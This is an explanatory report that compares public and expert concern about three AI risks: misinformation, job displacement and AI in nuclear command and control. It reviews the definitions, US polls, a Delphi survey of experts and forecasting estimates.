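# Misinformation, lost jobs and AI in nuclear decisions: three fears about advanced AI and how they compare

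## What the three fears are and the terms needed to compare them

General-purpose AI is software that can do many kinds of task. The best-known type is the large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text and can then hold a conversation, write code, summarise documents and operate other software. Three fears about general-purpose AI recur in public debate: that it will spread falsehoods on a large scale, that it will take people's jobs, and that it will be used in decisions about whether to use nuclear weapons. Falsehoods and job losses build up over millions of small events, while a nuclear launch is a single event that may never happen. A person can hold any one of these fears and reject the other two.

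People mostly voice these three fears as warnings, which are hard to compare. Each fear is easier to examine when stated as a claim that evidence could support or refute.

The claim about misinformation is that AI leads more people to believe false things and act on those beliefs, for example when they vote or refuse a vaccine. Misinformation is false or misleading information, whatever the intent behind it. Disinformation is misinformation spread in order to deceive. A deepfake is synthetic or altered video, image or audio that depicts something that did not happen. Counting deepfakes does not test the claim, because a fake that nobody believes adds no false beliefs. The claim would be wrong if people exposed to AI-made falsehoods held no more false beliefs than similar people who were not exposed. It would be partly wrong if exposure changed people's beliefs but not their behaviour.

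The claim about work is that AI removes work faster than people can find new work. Displacement is the loss of work by people whose tasks machines take over. It need not raise total unemployment, since displaced workers may find other jobs. If they found comparable work about as fast as AI removed their old work, the claim would be wrong even though displacement had occurred. Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. High exposure does not show whether the jobs will disappear. A translator whose software drafts half her pages may lose her job, or she may keep it and translate twice as much, perhaps at a lower rate per page.

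The third claim is that AI in nuclear command and control makes nuclear use more likely. Nuclear command and control, often shortened to NC3 (the third C is "communications"), covers the sensors, communications, people and procedures a state uses to detect an attack, decide on nuclear use and pass on orders. The claim could be true even if AI only sorted radar signals or drafted options for a president, and a person still made the final decision. Requiring a person to make that decision is called human control, or keeping a human in the loop. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence contradicts it, can weaken this control. Escalation is a step that makes a conflict more violent or dangerous, up to nuclear use, and it can begin well before anyone considers a launch. This claim is the hardest of the three to test because no state has used a nuclear weapon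 in war since 1945. Researchers have no rate of nuclear use to compare before and after AI, so they have to examine the steps that could lead to it.

### Where the fears came from

The fear about work is the oldest of the three. English textile workers broke machines in the 1810s, and in 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes popularised the phrase "technological unemployment". He meant unemployment that occurs when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. People now make almost the same claim about AI.

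The fear about nuclear decisions dates from the Cold War. From the late 1950s, the United States ran SAGE, a network of computers that combined radar reports into one picture of approaching bombers. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union introduced Perimeter, a partly automatic system meant to pass on a launch order if an attack had killed the leadership. False alarms in early-warning systems sustained the fear that a machine's mistake could start a war.

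The fear of AI-generated misinformation is recent in its present form. In February 2019 OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2, partly because it feared that people would use the model to produce fake news in bulk. It released the full version that November.

Two public statements in 2023 brought such worries to a much larger audience. In the Future of Life Institute's open letter of 22 March, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the signatories called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They asked whether people should let machines "flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth" and whether society should automate away all jobs, including the fulfilling ones. The institute lists 31,810 signatures. On 30 May, another nonprofit, the Center for AI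 Safety, announced a one-sentence statement in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The signatories, who included the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Researchers have since put the same sentence to other groups, including an audience at Harvard in Kestin and Soares's *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

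Neither the March letter nor the May statement is evidence for the third fear, about AI in nuclear decisions. The letter does not mention nuclear weapons. The statement mentions nuclear war, so it is easy to misread as a warning about AI in nuclear command, but its signatories used the comparison to show how seriously governments should take extinction and did not claim that AI would cause a nuclear war.

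### What current systems can do

By November 2026 general-purpose AI systems could out-argue most people in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants, in which AI systems shifted opinions on policy further than champion debaters did, even after the debaters had done hours of paid research. AI systems can also carry out long tasks. METR, a nonprofit that tests them, measures this ability with a "time horizon", defined in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* as the length of task, in a human expert's working time, at which a system should succeed at a given rate, usually half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth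 of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), relaying the news outlet The Information, put the tasks within reach of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about one human work week, with the length doubling roughly every 3.6 months. To do such work, a model needs software tools. Developers connect it to a program that lets it open files, run code and act on the results, and they call the combination an agent. OpenAI designed GPT-6.2 Astra, which it launched on 17 November, for jobs such as building a valuation workbook, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Results on real work are more mixed. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents complete 46 percent of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on actual work from the research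 group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees.

### Added risk

Bad things that involve AI are not all bad things that AI causes. Added risk is the difference between the harm that one should expect with AI and the harm that one should expect without it:

added risk = expected harm with AI − expected harm without AI

Expected harm is the sum, over all possible harms, of each harm's size multiplied by its probability. Suppose an AI-based system mistakes a flock of birds for a missile, and the old radar it replaced would have made the same mistake. The false alarm is dangerous, but it would have happened anyway, so it is not a harm of AI. If the new system recognises the birds, the added risk is negative because AI has prevented a false alarm. Even if both systems raise identical alarms, AI can add risk if officers trust the new system more and so act on its alarms more quickly.

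Everything depends on the "without AI" term, which nobody observes directly. Hackenburg and colleagues stress this for persuasion, arguing that its benefits turn on how AI compares with whatever it displaces, and that much ordinary political advocacy is already selective or misleading. Their own numbers show how far the choice of baseline can move the answer. In the conversations that they later followed up, AI had at first shifted agreement with a policy by 12.9 percentage points and human persuaders by 7.3, both measured against a chat on a neutral topic. A campaign that swaps its human persuaders for AI therefore gains 5.6 points per conversation. A campaign that uses AI to reach people whom it could never have afforded to talk to gains the full 12.9. (These are effects on opinion, and a changed opinion need not be a false belief.)

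The baseline for job losses changes over time, because firms close and recessions happen with or without AI. A count of dismissals that employers blame on AI is therefore of little use without an estimate of how many of those workers would have lost their jobs anyway.

### Likelihood, severity, timing and reversibility

Likelihood is the probability that a harm occurs within a stated period. The length of the period matters because a risk of 1 percent a year, if it stays constant and each year is independent of the last, comes to about 40 percent over fifty years (1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.395). Likelihood fits a nuclear launch, which either happens or does not, more naturally than it fits misinformation or job loss, which come in degrees. AI already causes some misinformation, so it is more useful to ask how likely a harm of this kind is to pass a given level, such as AI pushing unemployment above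 10 percent.

Severity is how many people a harm affects and how badly. The three fears lack a common unit of severity, since misinformation is measured in false beliefs, job loss in lost wages, and AI in nuclear decisions in deaths. Catastrophic harm is harm above a stated threshold, which differs between studies. A threshold of one million deaths includes many events that a threshold of a tenth of humanity, some 800 million people, would exclude, so readers can't interpret a probability of "catastrophe" without knowing the threshold.

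Timing covers when a harm begins and how quickly it then grows. Job losses spread over twenty years would leave time to retrain workers and change tax law, but the same losses over two years would not. A nuclear crisis can begin and end within hours.

Reversibility is whether people can undo a harm, how soon, and with how much money and effort. Some harms fade without any repair. When Hackenburg and colleagues went back to their participants five to ten months later, the 12.9-point effect of AI had shrunk to 1.9. If such an effect had tipped an election in the meantime, the result would still stand, so the reversibility of a belief has to be judged separately from that of its consequences. A displaced worker may find a new job but never recover the old wage. Deaths cannot be reversed, and a society that has suffered a large nuclear exchange may also have lost the means to rebuild.

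### Observed and forecast harms

Some of what people fear has already happened. AI-made falsehoods circulate, and enough firms use AI for economists to look for its effects in employment records. Nobody has observed a nuclear detonation that AI helped cause, so that harm is entirely a forecast. The other two fears combine observation and forecast. For example, researchers can observe that a deepfake is circulating, but they have to infer that it changed an election result, and that inference is often weak.

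Forecasts about work rely heavily on measurements of what AI can do, but those measurements are far from showing that jobs will be lost. METR gives three reasons why even an eight-hour time horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs. First, it compares AI with people new to the task, such as recent hires, and someone who knows the project would get far more done in eight hours. Second, its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Third, most jobs also involve dealing with other people and have goals that no program can score. The November update included some tasks that are harder to score, and AI systems did worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review, says METR's staff found none of the tests that AI systems designed for them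 useful. It also says newer models reached "borderline above the bar" on such design work, which is hard to reconcile with the first finding but suggests improvement on a year earlier.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that extrapolations from METR's chart greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can handle, and that the overstatement is growing. He has a point about what AI can handle now, but the figures OpenAI published also show improvement, with estimated success on tasks of four to eight hours rising from 13 percent in March to 35 percent in October. Forecasters who accept both points can still disagree by years about when AI will do most of what an office worker does.

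"Near-term" describes when a harm might happen and "catastrophic" describes how severe it would be, although debate about AI often treats the two as opposites. A nuclear war next year would be both, while a modest fall in one trade's wages that begins in twenty years would be neither. In the preamble to the May 2023 statement, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers wrote of "important and urgent risks from AI" and then of its "most severe risks". In the Center for AI Safety press release, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, counted misinformation among the immediate risks, attached the threat to human existence to future systems, and wanted governments to deal with both. AI in nuclear command fits neither of his categories, since a state could put today's software into a warning system and the resulting harm could be among the worst that people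 can do to one another.

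## How the public ranks its worries about AI

Americans don't rank their worries about AI consistently. In surveys from 2025 and 2026, their top worry was sometimes misinformation, sometimes job loss, and sometimes hacking or electricity bills. Opinion shifted over those two years, but much of the difference between surveys comes from what pollsters asked and how they let people answer.

Misinformation was the most common concern when the polling firm Verasight asked 1,519 adults in September 2025 how concerned they were about several issues. According to Verasight's *What worries people about AI* (May 2026), 86% were at least somewhat concerned about misinformation, 82% about AI taking jobs and 81% about bias. The survey asked about "misinformation in AI output", which covers a chatbot that gets a tax deadline wrong as well as a fake video of a candidate, so some of the 86% may have been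 worried only that AI makes mistakes.

Job loss led in a far larger survey by Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude models. The polling firm YouGov questioned 51,993 people for it in late 2025, and 64% were worried about job loss, 56% about people becoming unable to think for themselves, and 52% about misinformation. Anthropic sells AI, and it links the results to policies it already promotes. It also reports a finding that suits its business, that people who use AI at work every day worry less about job loss than people who don't use it at all (54% against 70%). But it published unflattering results too. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about AI, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. Nothing suggests that Anthropic's commercial interest affected the ranking of the harms, though the company chose the 20 harms on the list.

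In *Study Report*, for the website Clearer Thinking, Travis M. had 403 people rate 16 concerns one at a time. Misinformation came first and job loss fourth. Hacking came first in an October 2026 ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, according to ABC's account in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. In the Pew Research Center survey that McClain and Park (2026) report in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, respondents gave their general feeling about AI and then a forecast about jobs. They did not rank their worries, so the survey does not show that job loss is the leading fear, though people sometimes cite it as proof.

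| Survey | Dates and sample | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | 3–8 September 2025; 1,519 US adults | Rated their concern about each issue; figures are for "somewhat concerned" or more | Misinformation in AI output 86%, jobs 82%, bias 81% |
| Travis M. | October 2025; 403 people in the US | Read a definition of each of 16 concerns and rated it from 0 to 4; order is by average | Misinformation, scams and manipulation, authoritarian control, job loss |
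| Anthropic | 1 November–11 December 2025; 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over | Flagged harms of personal concern on a list of 20, then rated their worry; figures are for "somewhat worried" or more | Job loss 64%, dependence on AI 56%, misinformation 52% |
| McClain and Park | 22–28 June 2026; 3,488 US adults | Said whether they felt more concerned, more excited or both equally; said whether AI will mean more or fewer jobs over 20 years | More concerned 52%; fewer jobs 71% |
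| The Pulse of NH | 9–13 October 2026; 2,545 US adults, with half that number for some questions | Judged possible consequences of AI's growth; figures are for "high risk" | Hacking 73%, loss of many jobs 65%, losing the ability to decide without AI 62%, inequality 54%, extinction 33% |

### How the question shapes the order

When people rate each item separately, many express worry about all of them. Travis M. found that people who were more concerned than average about one of the 16 items tended to be more concerned about all the others (the average correlation was 0.48). A single general level of worry accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. The gaps between items were therefore small, and many items next to each other in the ranking had overlapping margins of error. The results also depend on which answers count as concern. In Verasight's poll, concern about misinformation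 falls from 86% to 58% if only the "very" and "extremely" concerned answers are counted.

Surveys that ask people to name their biggest worry can rank two worries in the opposite order from surveys that ask about each worry separately, even when people's views are the same. Suppose that, in a group of ten, four people worry only about losing their jobs. The other six all worry somewhat about misinformation, but it is the biggest worry for only two of them, while two worry more about fraud and two about privacy. When asked about each worry separately, six people say they worry about misinformation and four about job loss. When asked for their biggest worry, four name job loss and two name misinformation.

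Percentages are lower in polls that count only one answer per person. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 29% gave higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24% blackouts and 21% job loss. In a Pew survey covered by The Verge Today's *Pew research americans want ai out of their personal lives*, 18% named misinformation as their main worry, fewer than named damage to human abilities and connections. Pew's 18% and Verasight's 86% measure different things, and many of the people who named another worry in the Pew survey may have been concerned about misinformation too.

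When respondents pick their top three worries, second and third choices also count, so a worry that few people put first can still rank highest. Anthropic used this format for hopes about AI, where curing diseases came first with 48%, and warned that readers could not compare those percentages with the ones for fears. In a tick-all-that-apply question, respondents can choose as many worries as they like, but an unticked box may mean that they aren't worried or only that they didn't read that far. Anthropic's flagging step may have missed some mildly worried people in this way, which could partly explain why its figure for misinformation is 34 points below Verasight's.

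When people answer freely, they can raise worries that pollsters didn't list. Anthropic also ran long interviews with about 81,000 Claude users around the world. Their most common concern was that AI is unreliable, followed by job loss, according to gentic.news' summary, *Anthropic Survey of 80,508 Users Reveals AI's Dual Perception*. Clearer Thinking's list of 16 concerns had no separate entry for unreliability, although it is an obvious complaint for somebody who uses a chatbot every day.

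The list of worries in a survey also limits which one can come first. Hacking ranked first in ABC's October poll, but ABC's account includes no result for misinformation, so the ranking is not evidence that people worry more about hacking than about misinformation. Clearer Thinking's list left out data centres and their energy use, as Travis M. acknowledges, so electricity could not have come first in that study.

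People are more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs in general than on their own. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released in March, 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56% a year earlier. Only 30% of those with jobs were concerned that AI would make their own job obsolete, up from 21%. Lange and Rozen (2026) report in *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* that half feared for a job in their household, a share between those two. In an earlier Reuters/Ipsos poll, relayed by BusinessWorld, 71% were concerned that AI would put "too many people out of work permanently". The 70% and 71% figures overstate how many Americans fear for their own jobs, since both are more than twice the 30% of workers who said they did.

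### Fraud, privacy, electricity and loss of control

Several other common worries rival job loss and misinformation. Scams and manipulation came second among Clearer Thinking's 16 concerns, and criminal use was among the five most common fears in Anthropic's survey. Privacy ranks high whenever pollsters ask about it. Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* reported that in April 2026, 63% of 1,001 registered voters thought AI hurts privacy, and 56% thought it hurts job creation.

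Electricity is a newer worry that has grown as more data centres are built. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 65% opposed an AI data centre in their community, and 72% of those opponents chose electricity costs as a reason from a list of three. In the Politico poll, support for a data centre nearby fell from 37% to 23% if it would add $5 a month to people's bills. Concern about AI's effect on the environment has also risen. Boston 25 News' *There's one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* describes a poll by AP-NORC and the University of Chicago in which 53% were "extremely" or "very" concerned in 2026, up from 41% in 2025.

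Loss of control can look like a leading worry or a minor one, depending on the question. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) covers an AP-NORC poll in which about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. In September, after a run of warnings about rogue AI agents, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which has the same title as the March release, found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Two weeks later, only 33% in the ABC poll saw a "high risk" of human extinction. These results can be reconciled, since Quinnipiac asked about something that could "potentially" happen, and a person can be concerned about a remote possibility. In the Quinnipiac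 poll, 38% were *very* concerned, close to ABC's 33%.

Several polls with different formats have found that Americans worry more about what people will do with AI than about what AI will do by itself. When Quinnipiac made respondents choose in September, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports the same order from a survey of 2,051 adults that month, in which most people worried about both. Anthropic's respondents also mentioned criminal use, surveillance and terrorism more often than AI "going rogue". Because the polls agree, this finding is firmer than any claim about which worry comes first.

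### The missing question about nuclear weapons

None of these polls has a published result on AI in decisions about nuclear weapons, and the closest questions are about other military uses. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 51% opposed letting the military use AI to select targets and 36% supported it. The youngest adults opposed it by 69% to 24%, while the oldest supported it by 47% to 32%. The public as a whole was almost evenly split on using AI for military surveillance. Birnbaum (2026), in *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*, notes that the poll's interviews followed reports that the Pentagon had used Anthropic's technology in operations in Venezuela and Iran.

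In a 2025 survey, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation showed 1,202 adults the arguments for and against an international treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's decision. Majorities found the arguments on both sides convincing, and 74% then favoured a treaty, down from 81% in 2024. Among the 16 worries that Clearer Thinking's participants rated, "slaughterbots" (armed AI drones) came sixth.

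None of these findings can substitute for a question about AI in nuclear decisions. Opposing a policy is different from worrying that it will cause harm, and a person might accept AI that identifies an enemy tank but object to AI being involved in a nuclear launch. Some people who saw a high risk of extinction may have had nuclear war in mind, but ABC's figure doesn't separate them from people who were thinking of rogue machines. The findings therefore don't show that the public cares less about AI in nuclear decisions than about jobs or misinformation. To compare the three worries, pollsters would need to put them on one list, with the same answer scale and similarly worded consequences.

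### Other countries

Nearly all of these figures are American, and Americans are unusually worried. In a Pew survey of June 2025, half of them were more concerned than excited about AI. Concern was lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed, according to *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026). Pew's international report, *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), gives a median share of 34% who were more concerned than excited across all 25 countries. The share was 50% in Italy, the same as in the United States, and 16% in South Korea.

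That survey compares the general mood across countries, so it cannot show whether South Koreans, for example, rank misinformation above job loss. Anthropic's interviews covered many countries and asked about particular worries, but included only people who had chosen to use Claude. The American ranking, itself tentative, may therefore not hold in other countries.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

The psychologist Paul Slovic gave the best-known explanation of why people fear some hazards more than others. His *Perception of Risk* (1987) describes studies in which people rated dozens of hazards, from bicycles to nuclear reactors, on qualities such as how new they were and whether those exposed could control them. Two factors accounted for most of the variation. "Dread" combined a feeling of dread with lack of control, fatal consequences, the potential for catastrophe and an unfair spread of risks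 and benefits. "Unknown risk" combined being new, hard to observe, poorly understood and slow to show effects. The higher a hazard scored on dread, the riskier laypeople thought it was and the more strictly they wanted it regulated. Experts' judgments followed expected deaths more closely.

Extinction ranks near the bottom of people's worries about AI, although a simple application of this theory would put it near the top because it is deadly, uncontrollable and new. In the ABC poll, extinction had the lowest share of the five risks, and Clearer Thinking's participants ranked superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) thirteenth of 16. Job loss, which kills nobody directly and has been caused by machines for centuries, ranks much higher. Anthropic points out that the most common fears in its survey all have precedents in earlier technologies.

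The theory can account for part of this. "High risk" mixes how bad an outcome would be with how likely it is, and many people may see extinction as terrible but improbable. Slovic's link between dread and the demand for regulation also fits Quinnipiac's September poll, in which 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. Most Americans also want the government to prevent a lack of control, which is one ingredient of dread. But the theory doesn't explain much about the order of worries, because both high and low concern about extinction would count as support for it.

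Unfamiliarity explains worry even less well, at least if it means knowing little about AI. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 50% of people who felt they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who felt they knew hardly anything. Generation Z reported knowing more than older adults did and was the most pessimistic about jobs. Travis M. found no relation between self-reported knowledge and concern. Anthropic's daily users were less worried, which fits the unfamiliarity explanation, but optimists may simply use AI more. Slovic, however, meant how unknown the hazard seems, and even a well-informed person can find AI's future effects very hard to know. A proper test would compare people's worry about each AI harm with how they score that harm on Slovic's qualities.

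Nuclear war was among the most dreaded hazards in his studies, so people might rank AI in launch decisions high if it were on the list. That is only a guess, though, because extinction ranked low.

### Whether talk of extinction crowds out other worries

Critics of the 2023 warnings about extinction argued that they distracted from harms that AI already causes. If the critics were right, the rankings above would depend partly on what had been in the news. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this "distraction hypothesis" in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about its immediate effects, such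 as bias or misinformation, or about its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi then measured how concerned participants were about catastrophic and immediate risks.

Headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe without reducing their concern about immediate harms. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe. This fits Clearer Thinking's data, where worries rise and fall together, and is hard to reconcile with the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry to divide among risks.

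The experiments are good evidence about how a few headlines affect an individual reader, but weaker evidence about the effects of months of coverage. They also don't address another version of the criticism. Newspapers have limited front pages and legislatures have limited time, so talk of extinction could push job loss or misinformation off the agenda even if every voter stayed just as worried about them.

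## How experts rank the same risks

Specialists in AI risk share the public's worry about misinformation, but they are more worried about weapons and cyberattacks. They rank job loss high mainly when they assume that governments and companies take precautions. The most detailed evidence comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks.

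They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer the same questions over several rounds, see one another's anonymous answers and may revise their own. In the first round, in September 2025, each expert picked the risks they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm (negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic) according to how likely each level was over the next five years. They did this once for "business as usual", with no new precautions against AI risks, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which governments and organisations make cost-effective efforts. In October and November, the experts saw charts of the group's answers and their colleagues' written reasons, and could change their scores. Of the 272 experts, 214 finished all three rounds.

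### Scores for misinformation, work and weapons

Saeri and colleagues calculated two numbers from the points. One is the average share of points on "catastrophic", which they treat as the probability of catastrophe. The other is mean severity, on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Mean severity can hide large differences at the top of the scale. An expert who puts 50 points on "substantial" and 50 on "severe" has a mean of 3.5 and gives catastrophe no chance. Another who spreads the points 10, 10, 30, 20 and 30, from negligible to catastrophic, has the same mean but gives catastrophe a 30% chance.

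Weapons and cyberattacks have almost the same mean severity as false information, at 3.49 and 3.44, but the panel gave them a 21.0% chance of catastrophe by 2030, compared with 12.8% for false information. The margins of error overlap, so even the gap between these percentages is less certain than it looks.

Three of the 24 risks cover what this report calls misinformation. "False information" covers AI systems that mislead people inadvertently. "Loss of consensus reality" covers personalised falsehoods that leave people without shared facts. "Disinformation and influence" covers deliberate campaigns, along with surveillance and censorship. Job loss falls mainly under "inequality and unemployment", which also includes worse working conditions. Saeri and colleagues show some scores only on charts, so several entries below are limits inferred from their statements about the whole set of risks.

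| Risk | Experts claiming knowledge | Mean severity, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe with mitigations | Experts naming it among their top three concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (margin 15.1–27.5%) | 12% | 26.8% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (margin 8.9–18.1%) | 7% | 21.6% or less |
| Loss of consensus reality | 112 | 3.44 or less | over 5% | 5–10% | 21.6% |
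| Disinformation and influence | 96 | 3.44 or less | over 5% | 5–10% | 22.1% |
| Inequality and unemployment | 66 | 3.44 or less | over 10% | 11% | 21.6% or less |

The 7% figure for false information comes from the marketing news site PPC Land. It is consistent with the limits in the study, but it may be wrong, because the site wrongly reported in the same article that fraud was the panel's top concern.

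The order changes when the experts assume mitigations. Their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks falls by 9 points, to 12%, about level with inequality and unemployment, and both rank above false information. The experts seem to regard economic harm as harder to prevent. One wrote that inequality is "deeply entrenched in economic and social systems", and Saeri and colleagues point out that technical safeguards inside an AI model can't fix a problem that comes from who owns the technology. But the researchers deliberately kept their description of mitigations short. One expert may have imagined safety tests for new models and another a large retraining programme, so differences of a few points are weak evidence of how the risks compare.

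All the experts, whatever their specialism, also chose the three risks that concerned them most. The list divides misinformation into disinformation and loss of consensus reality. Between 22.1% and 43.7% of the experts must have chosen at least one of these, depending on how many chose both. If few chose both, a single entry for misinformation would have ranked above weapons and cyberattacks.

### What counts as a catastrophe

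A harm counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did intangible damage on a similar scale, such as a global collapse of democracy. A war and a few bad years in the labour market can therefore both count as catastrophic. One participant calculated that if a million software engineers who earn $100,000 each lose a year's work, the loss is $100 billion. The participant called this "catastrophic harm" even though it could happen in a future that goes well for most people.

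Other participants thought AI had already passed the financial threshold. One put the losses from AI-assisted scams above $20 billion a year, or more than $100 billion over five years. Another, commenting on false information, doubted that any amount of money could keep the damage below $100 billion. People with that view would put nearly all their points on "catastrophic", and a few such answers can raise the average a lot. If nine experts say 2% and a tenth says 100%, the mean is 11.8%. Saeri and colleagues report that the panel disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe, so the 12.8% average for false information may be close to very few members' estimates.

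The scale's levels are also broad, with "severe" physical harm running from about a hundred deaths to a million, and "catastrophic" from a million to the end of humanity. Losses between $10 billion and $100 billion belong to no level, because Saeri and colleagues raised the catastrophic threshold after a pilot test without adding a level to fill the gap. They also concede that a permanent authoritarian regime may be closer to 100 million deaths than to the one million listed beside it. Any scale that combined democracy, money and lives would have drawn complaints, but on this one a 12% chance of catastrophe from weapons and an 11% chance from unemployment may refer to very different amounts of suffering.

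The scores also don't measure how much risk AI adds. According to MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, experts estimated how likely each level of harm was "to occur from" a given risk. The question did not mention a world without AI for comparison. One participant asked whether experts were supposed to make such a comparison, and the one who gave the example of the engineers did not make one. When Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, announced the results online, a reader named Vasco Grilo suggested that if the probabilities would hardly change when the question covered all sources of risk, AI may have become associated with dangers that it has not increased.

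The study's best-known result is that experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual. Saeri and colleagues warn against reading this as a high chance of at least one catastrophe, because they never asked about the combined risk and the catastrophes are probably correlated. That chance would be about 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸) if the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, but many of them overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities", which experts gave the highest chance of catastrophe, 21.5%.

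### AI in nuclear command is missing here too

None of the 24 risks is AI in nuclear command and control, so an expert worried about it had no obvious place to record that concern. The definition of weapons and cyberattacks mentions nuclear weapons, but it concerns people who deliberately use AI to build weapons or cause mass harm. A warning system that reports a false attack to an officer who trusts it could belong under "lack of capability or robustness", because the system failed, or under "overreliance and unsafe use", where the study's example of a critical situation is a medical emergency. Software that narrows a president's options might belong under "loss of human agency".

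The 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks is therefore not an estimate of the risk from AI in nuclear decisions. It includes malware that costs companies $100 billion without killing anyone. Overreliance ranked only 20th by severity, but this is not reassuring about nuclear decisions, since raters may have been thinking of lonely people using chatbots. The most relevant published comment describes national security as an area where "AI failures could trigger cascading geopolitical consequences". Like the public polls, the study does not compare all three fears.

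### Specialists and forecasters

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed people with at least two years' experience in a relevant job, such as AI governance, or at least three substantial publications on AI governance and risk. The panel included staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes and risk managers at large companies, but only nine participants said they worked at a leading AI company. Some experts put themselves forward through a public form. Of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track, 163 (20%) completed the survey. People who find AI alarming are more likely to choose a career in AI risk, and probably more likely to answer a long survey about it. Having experts score only the risks they specialised in may have strengthened this bias.

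The number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. The 66 who rated inequality and unemployment judged for themselves that they knew the subject, and they did not need training in labour economics to take part. About 79% of the panel lived in Europe or North America, though the question was about harm to the whole world.

Participants also had no tested record of accurate predictions. Forecasting tournaments collect probabilities from specialists and from superforecasters, who do have such a record. Saeri and colleagues cite tournament estimates of between 0.01% and 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030. The panel's estimate of 12.8% for false information alone is more than 36 times the higher figure.

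Much of that gap comes from different definitions of catastrophe. One tournament they cite required 800 million deaths, while the Delphi panel's threshold could be met by a million deaths, or by a large enough financial cost with no deaths. The participants also differ, and earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. The answer format may also contribute. Someone with no idea how to divide 100 points among five levels might put 20 on each, and 20% is close to the highest chance of catastrophe that the panel gave to any risk. Measuring how much each factor contributes would require asking both groups identical questions.

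Saeri and colleagues say their results are broadly in line with those of forecasting platforms, "within an order of magnitude". An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so by this loose standard 12.8% would be compatible with 1.3%, though a government would treat those two risks quite differently.

A newer survey comes closer to measuring how much risk AI adds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes questions the institute asked its panel between 19 May and 10 June 2026 about harm caused by AI, financial losses from cybercrime and large economies becoming authoritarian. For many of these questions, forecasters gave probabilities under different scenarios for AI progress. Comparing a forecaster's answers across scenarios gives an estimate of how much risk rapid progress adds, but not how much AI adds in total, because even the slowest scenario includes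 some AI.

### Surveys of AI researchers

People who study AI risk are a small part of the field, and researchers who build AI may view the risks differently. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* covers a 2023 survey in which the research organisation AI Impacts questioned 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. More than half of the respondents thought "substantial" or "extreme" concern was warranted about AI increasing misinformation, and more than half said the same about AI worsening inequality and strengthening authoritarian control.

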